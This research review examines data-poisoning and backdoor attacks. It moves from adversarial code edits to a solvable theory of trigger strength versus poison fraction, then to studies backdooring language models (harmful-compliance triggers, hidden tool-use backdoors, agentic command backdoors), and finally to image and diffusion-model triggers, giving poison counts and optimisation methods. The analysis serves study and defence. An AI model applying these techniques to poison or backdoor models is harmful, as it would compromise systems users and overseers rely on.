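BeamAttack stayed closest to the original code and succeeded least often, which fits a trade-off between similarity and success. But Strike both succeeded more often and stayed closer to the original than the other three attacks. Strike's wider choice of edits and its search method could both have helped. The five attacks had no common similarity limit, and each has only one pair of similarity and success figures, so the results don't show how Strike's success would change under a tighter constraint.

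Strike's attacks on models that detect security flaws succeeded 98.54% of the time, with a similarity of 97.38%. Those models classified only 64% to 65% of the unaltered functions correctly, so many of their correct answers were probably easy to change.

The similarity scores also don't show whether the edited code still works. Duan and colleagues checked the syntax and applied rules for each type of edit, such as keeping dependent statements in order. They compared behaviour by running the programs only in the test on security flaws, because most of the other examples were fragments that could not run on their own. They do not claim that the edited fragments are equivalent to the originals, so some of the successful edits may have changed what the code does.

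## A backdoor model that can be solved exactly

A backdoor attacker may have to hide both the poisoned training examples and the trigger. The fewer examples the attacker poisons, the stronger the trigger generally has to be. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates this trade-off for a model simple enough to solve with formulas.

The data form two classes of equal size, each normally distributed around its own centre. The source class has label +1 and the target class −1. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, adds αv to each example and changes its label to −1, where v is a vector of length 1 and α is the trigger's strength. After training, the attacker adds the same αv to new source inputs and succeeds when the model labels them −1. Because π is a fraction of the source class only, π = 0.01 means 50 poisoned examples in a training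 set of 10,000.

S is half the distance between the class centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A model trained on clean data classifies a share Φ(S) of inputs correctly, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. T converts the trigger's strength, α, into the same units. The examples below use S = 1.5, which gives 93.3% clean accuracy, and T = 1, so a trigger with α = 5 moves an input by five standard deviations.

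The formulas also assume that the trigger is perpendicular to the line between the class centres once the data are rescaled to make the noise equal in all directions. The trigger then has no effect on a clean model's predictions, so the model mislabels 6.7% of source inputs here, with or without the trigger.

Seddik and Seddik define the budget curve as the smallest α that reaches a chosen success rate at each value of π. A lower curve means the attacker can use a weaker trigger.

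### Why one model responds to α² and the other to α⁴

The linear model computes the score w·x + c. The second model is a single "quadratic neuron", which adds a squared term:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The direction u is the feature that the neuron measures, and β is the weight on the square of that measurement. Both models are trained by least squares, which minimizes the total squared difference between the scores and the labels +1 and −1.

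In the linear model, the poisoned examples shift the weights against the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to an input changes its score by α times that shift, as in the margin calculation for a linear classifier, so the total effect is proportional to πα².

Suppose u lines up with the trigger in the quadratic neuron. On clean data, (u·x)² has the same average in both classes, so training on clean data alone would set β to zero. The poisoned examples have a much larger (u·x)², about α², and all have the label −1, so adding them makes β negative, with a size proportional to πα². A triggered input also has (u·x)² of about α², so its score falls by an amount proportional to πα² × α² = πα⁴.

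A strong trigger lowers the score much more in the quadratic neuron than in the linear model. With π = 0.0001 and α = 10, the centre of the source class has a score of 0.69 without the trigger. The trigger lowers this score by 0.008 in the linear model and by about 0.34 in the quadratic neuron.

Seddik and Seddik use the two models to represent two ways of training a network. In feature learning, training changes the network's features, which are the patterns its internal units respond to. In lazy training, the features stay almost as they were at random initialisation, and only the way the network combines them changes. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given trigger. For an image with 3,072 input values, the typical overlap is about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, of the maximum. A squared feature in that direction would hardly react to the trigger, so a lazy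 network behaves much like the linear model.

### The success formulas and the budget curve

As π becomes very small and α grows to compensate, the success rates approach

linear model: Φ(−S + (1 + 2S²)/S × e/(e + 2)), where e = πα²T²,

feature learner: Φ(−S + (1 + 2S²)/S × q/(q + 4)), where q = πα⁴T⁴.

The fractions e/(e + 2) and q/(q + 4) rise from 0 towards 1 as the trigger gets stronger. For S = 1.5, both formulas become Φ(−1.5 + 3.67 × fraction). At π = 0.0001, they give these success curves:

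| Trigger strength α | Linear model | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 22% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 92% |
| 40 | 11% | 98% |
| 80 | 27% | 98% |
| 160 | 71% | 98% |
| 320 | 94% | 98% |

Both curves are S-shaped, but the feature learner's rises more steeply and at much smaller triggers. Lowering the limit on α from 20 to 10 would prevent most successful attacks on the feature learner, while lowering it from 80 to 40 would prevent almost none.

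To reach a success rate of 90%, the expression inside Φ has to equal 1.28, so the fraction has to be 0.759. This requires e = 6.29 or q = 12.57, which gives the budget curves

linear model: α = (6.29/π)^(1/2),

feature learner: α = (12.57/π)^(1/4).

| Poison fraction π | α for the linear model | α for the feature learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 19 |

α is proportional to π^(−1/2) for the linear model and to π^(−1/4) for the feature learner. Poisoning a hundredth as many examples therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong in the feature learner. An auditor who applied the linear model's law to a feature learner would overestimate the necessary trigger strength by a factor of about 4 at π = 0.01 and 13 at π = 0.0001.

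Under the same laws, an attacker who halves the trigger strength α must poison 4 times as many examples in the linear model and 16 times as many in the feature learner. The feature learner is easier to attack at small poison fractions, but a tighter limit on the trigger hinders the attack more.

These figures are approximations for small π. For the linear model, they nearly match the exact results. For the feature learner, the exact formulas give α = 7.7 instead of 6 at π = 0.01, and 19.4 instead of 19 at π = 0.0001. An attacker who used the approximate value of α = 6 at π = 0.01 would succeed about 80% of the time instead of 90%.

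### Why success stops short of 100%

In this model, no trigger is strong enough to make the attack succeed every time. As π tends to zero, the highest possible success rate for both the linear model and the feature learner is

Φ((1 + S²)/S),

or 98.5% for S = 1.5.

The ceiling comes from the way least squares fits the labels. However strong the trigger is, training brings the average score of the poisoned examples to about −1 and no lower. The model must also separate the clean classes, so it still gives weight to the direction between their centres. Noise in that direction changes the score of a triggered input with a standard deviation of S/(1 + S²), or 0.46. The backdoor fails on an input if this noise raises its score by more than 1, which is 2.17 standard deviations and happens 1.5% of the time.

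A backdoor trigger moves the input in only one direction, whereas some attacks can change an image in any way, and training has already adjusted the model to the trigger's strength. The ceiling is still at least 97.7%, because (1 + S²)/S is always at least 2.

### Why clean accuracy hardly changes

The poison makes the model slightly more likely to output −1, so it mislabels slightly more clean source inputs and slightly fewer clean target inputs. For small π, these two changes cancel to first order, so the average accuracy over both classes changes only in proportion to π².

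With S = 1.5 and π = 0.01, accuracy on the source class falls by about 0.28 percentage points, and accuracy on the target class rises by the same amount. A defender who checked only overall accuracy would see almost no change. Checking each class separately could in principle reveal the shift, but a shift this small would be hard to distinguish from chance.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a similar result for the loss on clean data in a broad class of smooth models. Training on clean data brings such a model to a minimum of this loss. A small amount of poison shifts the model from the minimum by a distance proportional to the poison rate. Because the loss is flat at the minimum, it rises only with the square of that distance.

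Real language models may not follow this rule. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage grew as a non-integer power of the poison rate, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare but informative examples and limited training time cause the difference. Their explanation gives exponents below 2, which would make small amounts of poison easier to notice than the square law implies. Their experiments tested general text corruption, not backdoors.

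### When a stronger trigger in training backfires

Seddik and Seddik assume that the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. In practice, an attacker may be able to make it strong in the training data but have to keep it weak afterwards, as with a sticker on a road sign. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study this case for linear classifiers with about as many input features as training examples. They prove that when the trigger's strength in use is fixed, the backdoor is most effective at some finite training strength and weakens beyond it.

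The linear model above shows why. For small π and T = 1, its weight on the trigger direction is proportional to

πα/(1 + πα²/2).

This weight peaks at α = √(2/π), or about 14 for π = 0.01. A stronger training trigger puts the poisoned examples so far from the others that a small weight gives them the right score, and that small weight has little effect on an input with a weaker trigger. Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned.

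The strength a trigger needs also depends on its direction. Both budget curves are proportional to 1/T, and T is large in directions where the data vary little. A trigger has to be twice as strong in a direction where the noise has twice the standard deviation. Seddik and Seddik say that triggers in high-variance directions need a smaller budget, but their formula implies the opposite. Flynn and colleagues also find that low-variance directions are best for the attacker, both in their theory and in the ResNet-18. The next section uses trained image models to examine whether people would notice such a trigger.

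### What the experiments test

Seddik and Seddik checked their laws on synthetic data and on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each image pair, they estimated the class averages and how pixel values vary together, then drew 10,000 training points from normal distributions with those properties. For poison fractions from 0.01 to 0.36, they searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success on 5,000 new points.

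When the results are plotted on logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the power. On all four datasets, the fitted slopes were about −1/4 for the quadratic neuron and −1/2 for the linear model, as predicted. This supports the calculations and shows that they work with a finite training set. But the models in this test trained on random points that share some statistics with the images, not on the images themselves, so the slopes do not show that real images follow the laws.

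The contrast is most striking on the MNIST data, where at π = 0.01 and α = 1 the attack succeeded on 97% of triggered inputs with feature learning and 15% with the linear model. However, clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85% respectively, although in theory it should be nearly equal. Something besides the response to the trigger must have differed, so feature learning's effect on the backdoor cannot explain the whole gap in attack success.

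The synthetic data give a fairer comparison because both models had 93% clean accuracy. With π = 0.01, the success rate was 8% for both models at α = 1, but at α = 5 it was 70% for the feature learner and 33% for the linear model.

Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network on each of the four datasets, once with its features nearly frozen and once with feature learning. The attacker could use a weaker trigger against the feature-learning version at every poison fraction. So feature learning also helps the attacker in networks larger than a single neuron, but this comparison doesn't establish that larger networks follow the π^(−1/4) law.

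The main formulas also simplify the problem by setting u to the ideal direction for detecting the trigger, instead of letting the neuron learn it. In a separate test with π = 0.1, Seddik and Seddik trained u. The trained u's overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum at α = 4 and 64% at α = 16, and the success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the best that any direction could give.

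Even a partial overlap can be enough, because in the theory the fourth-power effect dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 10% for π = 0.0001. The theory assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the best solution, so it doesn't show whether a large network would find the trigger's direction from a few poisoned examples among millions.

### Does the theory explain poisoned language models?

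Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a possible explanation for a surprising finding about language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

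Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. Larger models trained on more text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text also made little difference to how easily the smaller models were poisoned.

Fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to the formulas they fitted to these results, this hundredfold increase requires only three to five more poisoned examples.

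The theory is consistent with these results in one respect, which is that if a model learns features, the attacker can dilute the poison a great deal and compensate with a slightly stronger trigger. The training data grew about 22-fold between the smallest and largest language models. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, the required α would grow by a factor of 2.2 under the feature-learning law and 4.7 under the linear law. Under the feature-learning law, a trigger more than 2.2 times as strong as the smallest model required would still work on the largest.

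But Souly and colleagues did not make the trigger stronger for larger models. According to the theory, an attacker with a fixed trigger has to poison a fixed fraction of the data, so the number of poisoned documents should grow in proportion to the dataset. The theory also implies that poisoning a larger fraction should work better. In the experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed on the smallest model and 250 succeeded on the largest, even though the 100 made up about nine times as large a share of the training data.

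The theory could fit this result only if larger models also responded more strongly to the same trigger. That is plausible, since larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, but neither model size nor the number of training steps appears in the formulas. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor, which would make the number of poisoned documents matter more than their share of the training data.

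*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool-use backdoor in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The backdoor never reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data, but it often reached that level with about 1,000 or more.

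The number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour, and Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 study, restricts the claim of a near-constant number to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

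A larger share of poisoned training examples can weaken a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of 5,000 poisoned ones also strengthened the backdoor. The clean examples showed the model how to answer when the name was absent, which may have helped it link the German answers to the name.

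## Image backdoors with faint and with visible triggers

Some backdoor experiments on image models apply the similarity constraint to the poisoned training images, some to the images given to the model in use, and some to both, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Within each experiment, the effect of a tighter constraint depends on how well the attacker chose the perturbation.

### A faint trigger for each of 1,000 classes

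Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, built a backdoor attack on ImageNet classifiers with a separate trigger for each of the 1,000 classes. Adding the "otter" trigger to any photograph should make the model classify it as an otter. The attacker adds the same triggers to a few training images and relabels each with its trigger's class, so the same similarity limit applies to the poisoned training images and to the images altered after training.

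The limit uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is measured in decibels (dB). For pixel values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255/r),

where r is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. A higher PSNR means a fainter trigger, and every additional 6 dB halves r.

To generate the triggers, the attack minimises

0.99 × max(0, p − PSNR) + 0.01 × attack loss,

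where p is the chosen PSNR threshold. The attack loss is high while an already trained ResNet-18 fails to give the target label. The first term is zero whenever the PSNR is at least p, so making a trigger fainter than the threshold brings no reward. Each decibel below the threshold adds 0.99. By comparison, a model that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has an attack loss of 6.9, which adds only 0.069. Falling just 0.07 dB short of the threshold costs as much, so the threshold works almost like a fixed limit. The finished triggers had PSNRs between 0 and 0.7 dB above their thresholds.

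The table shows success rates against a new ResNet-18 trained on data in which 0.62% of the images were poisoned. Each rate is the share of all clean images that the model gave the target label once the trigger was added, averaged over the 1,000 classes.

| PSNR threshold | r at the threshold | Linked triggers | Unlinked triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 dB | 12.8/255 | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| 28 dB | 10.2/255 | 92.0% | 62.6% |
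| 30 dB | 8.1/255 | 91.3% | 15.1% |
| 32 dB | 6.4/255 | 83.4% | 1.7% |
| 34 dB | 5.1/255 | 82.0% | 1.1% |

(The paper prints the poison fraction for these results as 0.062%, but gives the same 91.3% elsewhere for 0.62%.)

The linked triggers come from a network that generates all 1,000 together and passes information between similar classes. Poisoned images for one class therefore also help the model learn the triggers of similar classes. When the threshold was raised from 26 to 34 dB, the success rate of the linked triggers fell by 11 percentage points, while the unlinked ones lost nearly all their success. The effect of a tighter threshold therefore depends on the attacker's method.

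Lin and colleagues also varied the poison fraction, with a default threshold of 30 dB, and compared their attack with Univ, an earlier one whose visible triggers have a PSNR of about 19 dB:

| Poison fraction | Poisoned images per class | Faint triggers | Univ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 72.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 85.8% | 74.9% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| 0.86% | 11 | 94.4% | 94.3% |

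The abstract gives 91.3% success at a poison fraction of 0.16%, but the detailed results give 72.0%. Despite this discrepancy, two poisoned images per class were enough for the faint triggers but far too few for the visible ones. With eight or more per class, the two attacks succeeded about equally often.

The triggers worked less well when the victim was a vision transformer instead of a ResNet. The success rate was 75.4% at a poison fraction of 0.62% and 5.1% at 0.16%.

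The word "imperceptible" in the paper's full title is based on two formulas, which give conflicting results for the triggers at 26 and 28 dB. Those triggers score better than Univ's visible triggers in decibels but worse on SSIM, with 0.69 and 0.78 against Univ's 0.82. From 30 dB upwards, the new triggers score better on both measures.

### Visible patches of different sizes

A patch trigger is meant to be visible, so the natural limit is its area, which works like an ℓ0 budget. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) put a checkerboard patch on training pictures for CLIP models and paired them with captions describing the attacker's chosen class. The patch was the same size in training and at test time. They poisoned 75 of 3 million pictures, or 0.0025%, and trained eight models for each patch size.

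| Patch, in pixels | Share of a 224 × 224 picture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.008% | No effective backdoor |
| 4 × 4 | 0.03% | The backdoor starts to work |
| 16 × 16 | 0.5% | Significantly stronger |
| 32 × 32 | 2% | No significant gain, and possibly a decline |

Measuring success rates directly would have taken too much computing time, so Carlini and Terzis instead measured how much more similar the embeddings of two patched pictures are than those of two ordinary pictures. In a test with 300 poisoned pictures, patched pairs had a similarity of 0.78, while ordinary pairs typically had 0.1. With that fraction of pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded about half the time when the model classified images by matching them to captions.

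Because of the plateau, reducing the largest allowed patch from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 would not help a defender. A limit of 2 × 2 would stop the attack, at least at this poison fraction.

The position of the patch mattered too. With 75 poisoned pictures, the model learned the backdoor only if the patch was always in the same corner. With more than about 300, placing the patch at random gave a stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the patch appeared in a new picture.

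### Changing only the training images

A clean-label attacker may alter training images slightly but must leave their labels correct. In *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), the attacker wants a model to mislabel one particular photograph, such as calling a certain otter a Labrador, but cannot alter that photograph. The similarity constraint applies only to the poisoned training images, where no pixel value may change by more than ε. The otter photograph itself sets off the error, so there is no separate trigger pattern.

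Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights according to the gradient of the loss on the training images. If the attacker could add the otter photograph with the label "Labrador", its gradient would teach the model the mistake directly. Gradient matching instead alters pictures of real Labradors so that their combined gradient points in the same direction. The attack minimises

1 − cos(g_target, g_poison),

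where g_target is the gradient that the mislabelled otter would produce and g_poison is the sum of the gradients from the altered Labradors.

Suppose a model had only two weights and g_target were (3, 4). If the unaltered Labrador pictures had a combined gradient of (4, −3), the cosine would be 0 and training on them would not help the attacker. Altering the pictures until their gradient became (4, 3) would raise the cosine to 0.96, and training on them would also push the model towards calling the otter a Labrador.

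The attack computes these gradients on one trained network whose weights stay fixed, but the victim trains a new network from scratch. The altered images therefore have to work throughout a training run that the attacker can't observe.

An attack succeeds only if the newly trained model gives the photograph the attacker's chosen label. The results for ResNet-18 were:

| Training data | ε | Poison fraction | Success |
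|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 4% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 6% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 0.05% | 80% |

Doubling ε on CIFAR-10 seems to have doubled the success rate, but the choice of photographs may explain some of the difference. The 45% comes from a separate benchmark with 100 test cases, while the results at 16/255 come from ten cases with eight trained models each. The ImageNet figure also comes from ten cases, with one trained model each.

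When the attacker wanted only one photograph mislabelled, poisoning more than 1% of CIFAR-10 hardly raised the success rate, since it was already close to its maximum. When the attacker tried to get four photographs mislabelled at once, the success rate per photograph rose from 36% with 1% of the data poisoned to 65% with 4%, then fell to 46% with 6%. Being allowed to poison more data cannot make the best possible attack worse, so the drop must come from an imperfect search or from chance.

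The quality of the search made a large difference under the same constraint. With ε at 16/255 and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Geiping and colleagues compared several versions of the attack:

- Running the optimisation for 50 steps gave 40% success, compared with 91% for the usual 250.
- The attack normally starts from eight random perturbations and keeps the result with the best-matched gradients. Using more of these restarts improved success even without any other change.
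- Victims often crop and flip training images at random. An attack that ignored this succeeded 32.5% of the time, while one that applied similar random changes during optimisation succeeded 91% of the time.
- Replacing gradient matching with the objectives of two earlier attacks cut success to below 4%.

A model of unknown design was harder to poison. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. Even with ε at 32/255 and a poison fraction of 0.1%, the model gave the attacker's chosen label in only one of five training runs.

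### Changing only the image in use

The opposite arrangement leaves the original backdoor in place and limits only what the attacker does to new images. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for alternative triggers, which are perturbations that look different from the planted trigger but produce the same label. They optimised a new one for each image. The table shows success against ResNet-18 with targeted projected gradient descent:

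| Training data | Planted trigger | ε = 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | White square | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | White square | 75.2% | 94.3% | 98.4% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | White square | 34.5% | 73.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Different for each image | 22.3% | 64.1% | 93.6% |

Success was near 100% at every limit in the first row, but it depended heavily on the limit in the last two. These rates may overstate how often the attack used the backdoor. A targeted attack can often force a chosen label on a network with no backdoor, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor was responsible.

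They therefore also tested a guided attack, which rewards changes that move the network's internal features in the same direction as the planted trigger. In most settings, its success rate passed 80% within 50 steps and rose little after 100. TinyImageNet was harder, especially with small budgets.

### When longer optimisation enlarges a trigger

As in other attacks with a fixed size limit, extra steps enlarge a trigger only until it reaches the limit. After that, they can only find a better trigger of about the same size. In the guided attack by Abad and colleagues, each step can change a pixel value by up to 2/255, so the largest change can reach 8/255 in about four steps and 32/255 in about 16. Any improvement between the 16th and 50th steps must therefore come from a better pattern or from larger changes to pixels that are still below the limit.

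*Witches' Brew* gives a clearer case. Its random starting perturbations already have a largest change close to ε, so a larger maximum change explains almost none of the rise in success from 40% to 91% between 50 and 250 steps. Success rose because the extra steps led to changes whose gradients matched the target better.

The PSNR threshold in *IU* works differently, because the optimiser can cross it but incurs a penalty. As in weighted-sum attacks at test time, steps can enlarge or shrink the perturbation. If the trigger starts out fainter than the threshold, it can grow without penalty until it reaches the threshold. If it starts out too visible, the penalty pushes strongly towards shrinking it. Once the trigger settles near the threshold, further steps mainly improve its pattern.

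### A better trigger can need fewer poisoned images

If optimisation finds a better trigger of the same size, the attacker can raise the success rate or poison fewer images. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), an early comparison, found that optimisation raised the success rate. The attack targeted a classifier of German traffic signs and changed no pixel value by more than 10/255, in either the poisoned images or the test images.

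One trigger was a fixed pattern that raised regularly spaced pixels by 10. The other came from an optimiser that pushed images of one class towards the decision boundary of the target class and projected the trigger back within the limit after each update. The optimised trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests, while the fixed pattern never reached 90%. The optimised trigger also needed fewer poisoned images to work well. However, it could change every pixel value, while the fixed pattern left many unchanged, so its advantage may come partly from a larger total change.

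Diffusion models provide stronger evidence that a good trigger reduces the amount of poisoned data needed. These models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, June 2026) added a trigger to the starting noise so that a backdoored model would generate a chosen picture, such as a hat. It also added the same trigger to the poisoned data used for fine-tuning. The similarity constraint applies to the starting noise. Each value in the trigger must lie between -0.15 and 0.15, and at most 20% of the values may be nonzero.

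Truong and Le optimise the trigger before any poisoning. They look for one that makes the clean model generate an image close to the target, so that fine-tuning has to change the model less. After each update, they clip trigger values that exceed the limit and keep only the largest fifth.

The table compares this attack with two earlier ones on CIFAR-10. VillanDiffusion uses a picture of a stop sign as its trigger. UIBDiffusion uses a faint trigger optimised on an image classifier instead of a diffusion model. The success rate is the share of generated pictures that closely match the chosen one.

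| Poison fraction | TooBad | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 98% | 38% | 16% |
| 10% | 99% | 96% | 74% |

TooBad did nearly as well with 1% of the data poisoned as VillanDiffusion did with 10%. The 50 optimisation steps took about five minutes, compared with about two hours for fine-tuning. UIBDiffusion's results suggest that a trigger optimised on the wrong kind of model doesn't bring the same benefit.

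Truong and Le also blended the trigger into the whole poisoned image instead of adding it as a patch, so the comparison with VillanDiffusion doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation. But the result fits the solvable model in the previous section, where a trigger in a more favourable direction also needs less poison.

### Faint traces of a backdoor that failed

A poisoned model can look clean because the attacker hid the backdoor well or because the model never learned it. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues measured the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in images, in a network's internal features and in its weights. They warn that a small trace in the features doesn't show that an attack is stealthy if the attack rarely succeeds.

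Their results for BppAttack, whose trigger slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image, show why. The trigger is very faint, with a PSNR of about 40.6 dB on TinyImageNet. Tajalli and colleagues measured how far it moved the internal features of a ResNet-18:

| Poison fraction | Success | Distance between triggered and ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.4% | 1.36 |
| 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.049 |

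The trigger was equally faint in both cases. At the lower poison fraction, the internal trace almost disappeared because the network had hardly learned to respond to the trigger.

Whether a faint trigger works can also depend on the type of network. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BppAttack succeeded 99.8% of the time on a ResNet-18 but only 3.5% on a small vision transformer. WaNet, which slightly warps the image, succeeded 98.5% of the time on the ResNet-18 and 22.1% on the transformer. A visible white patch and Narcissus both succeeded 100% of the time on both networks, but the Narcissus training trigger is faint only compared with the one used later to attack the trained model. The training images have a PSNR of 24.2 dB and a largest change of 16/255, while the attack images have a PSNR of 14.9 dB and a largest change of 48/255, so someone who inspected only the training data would see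 a third of the change that the attacker needs later.
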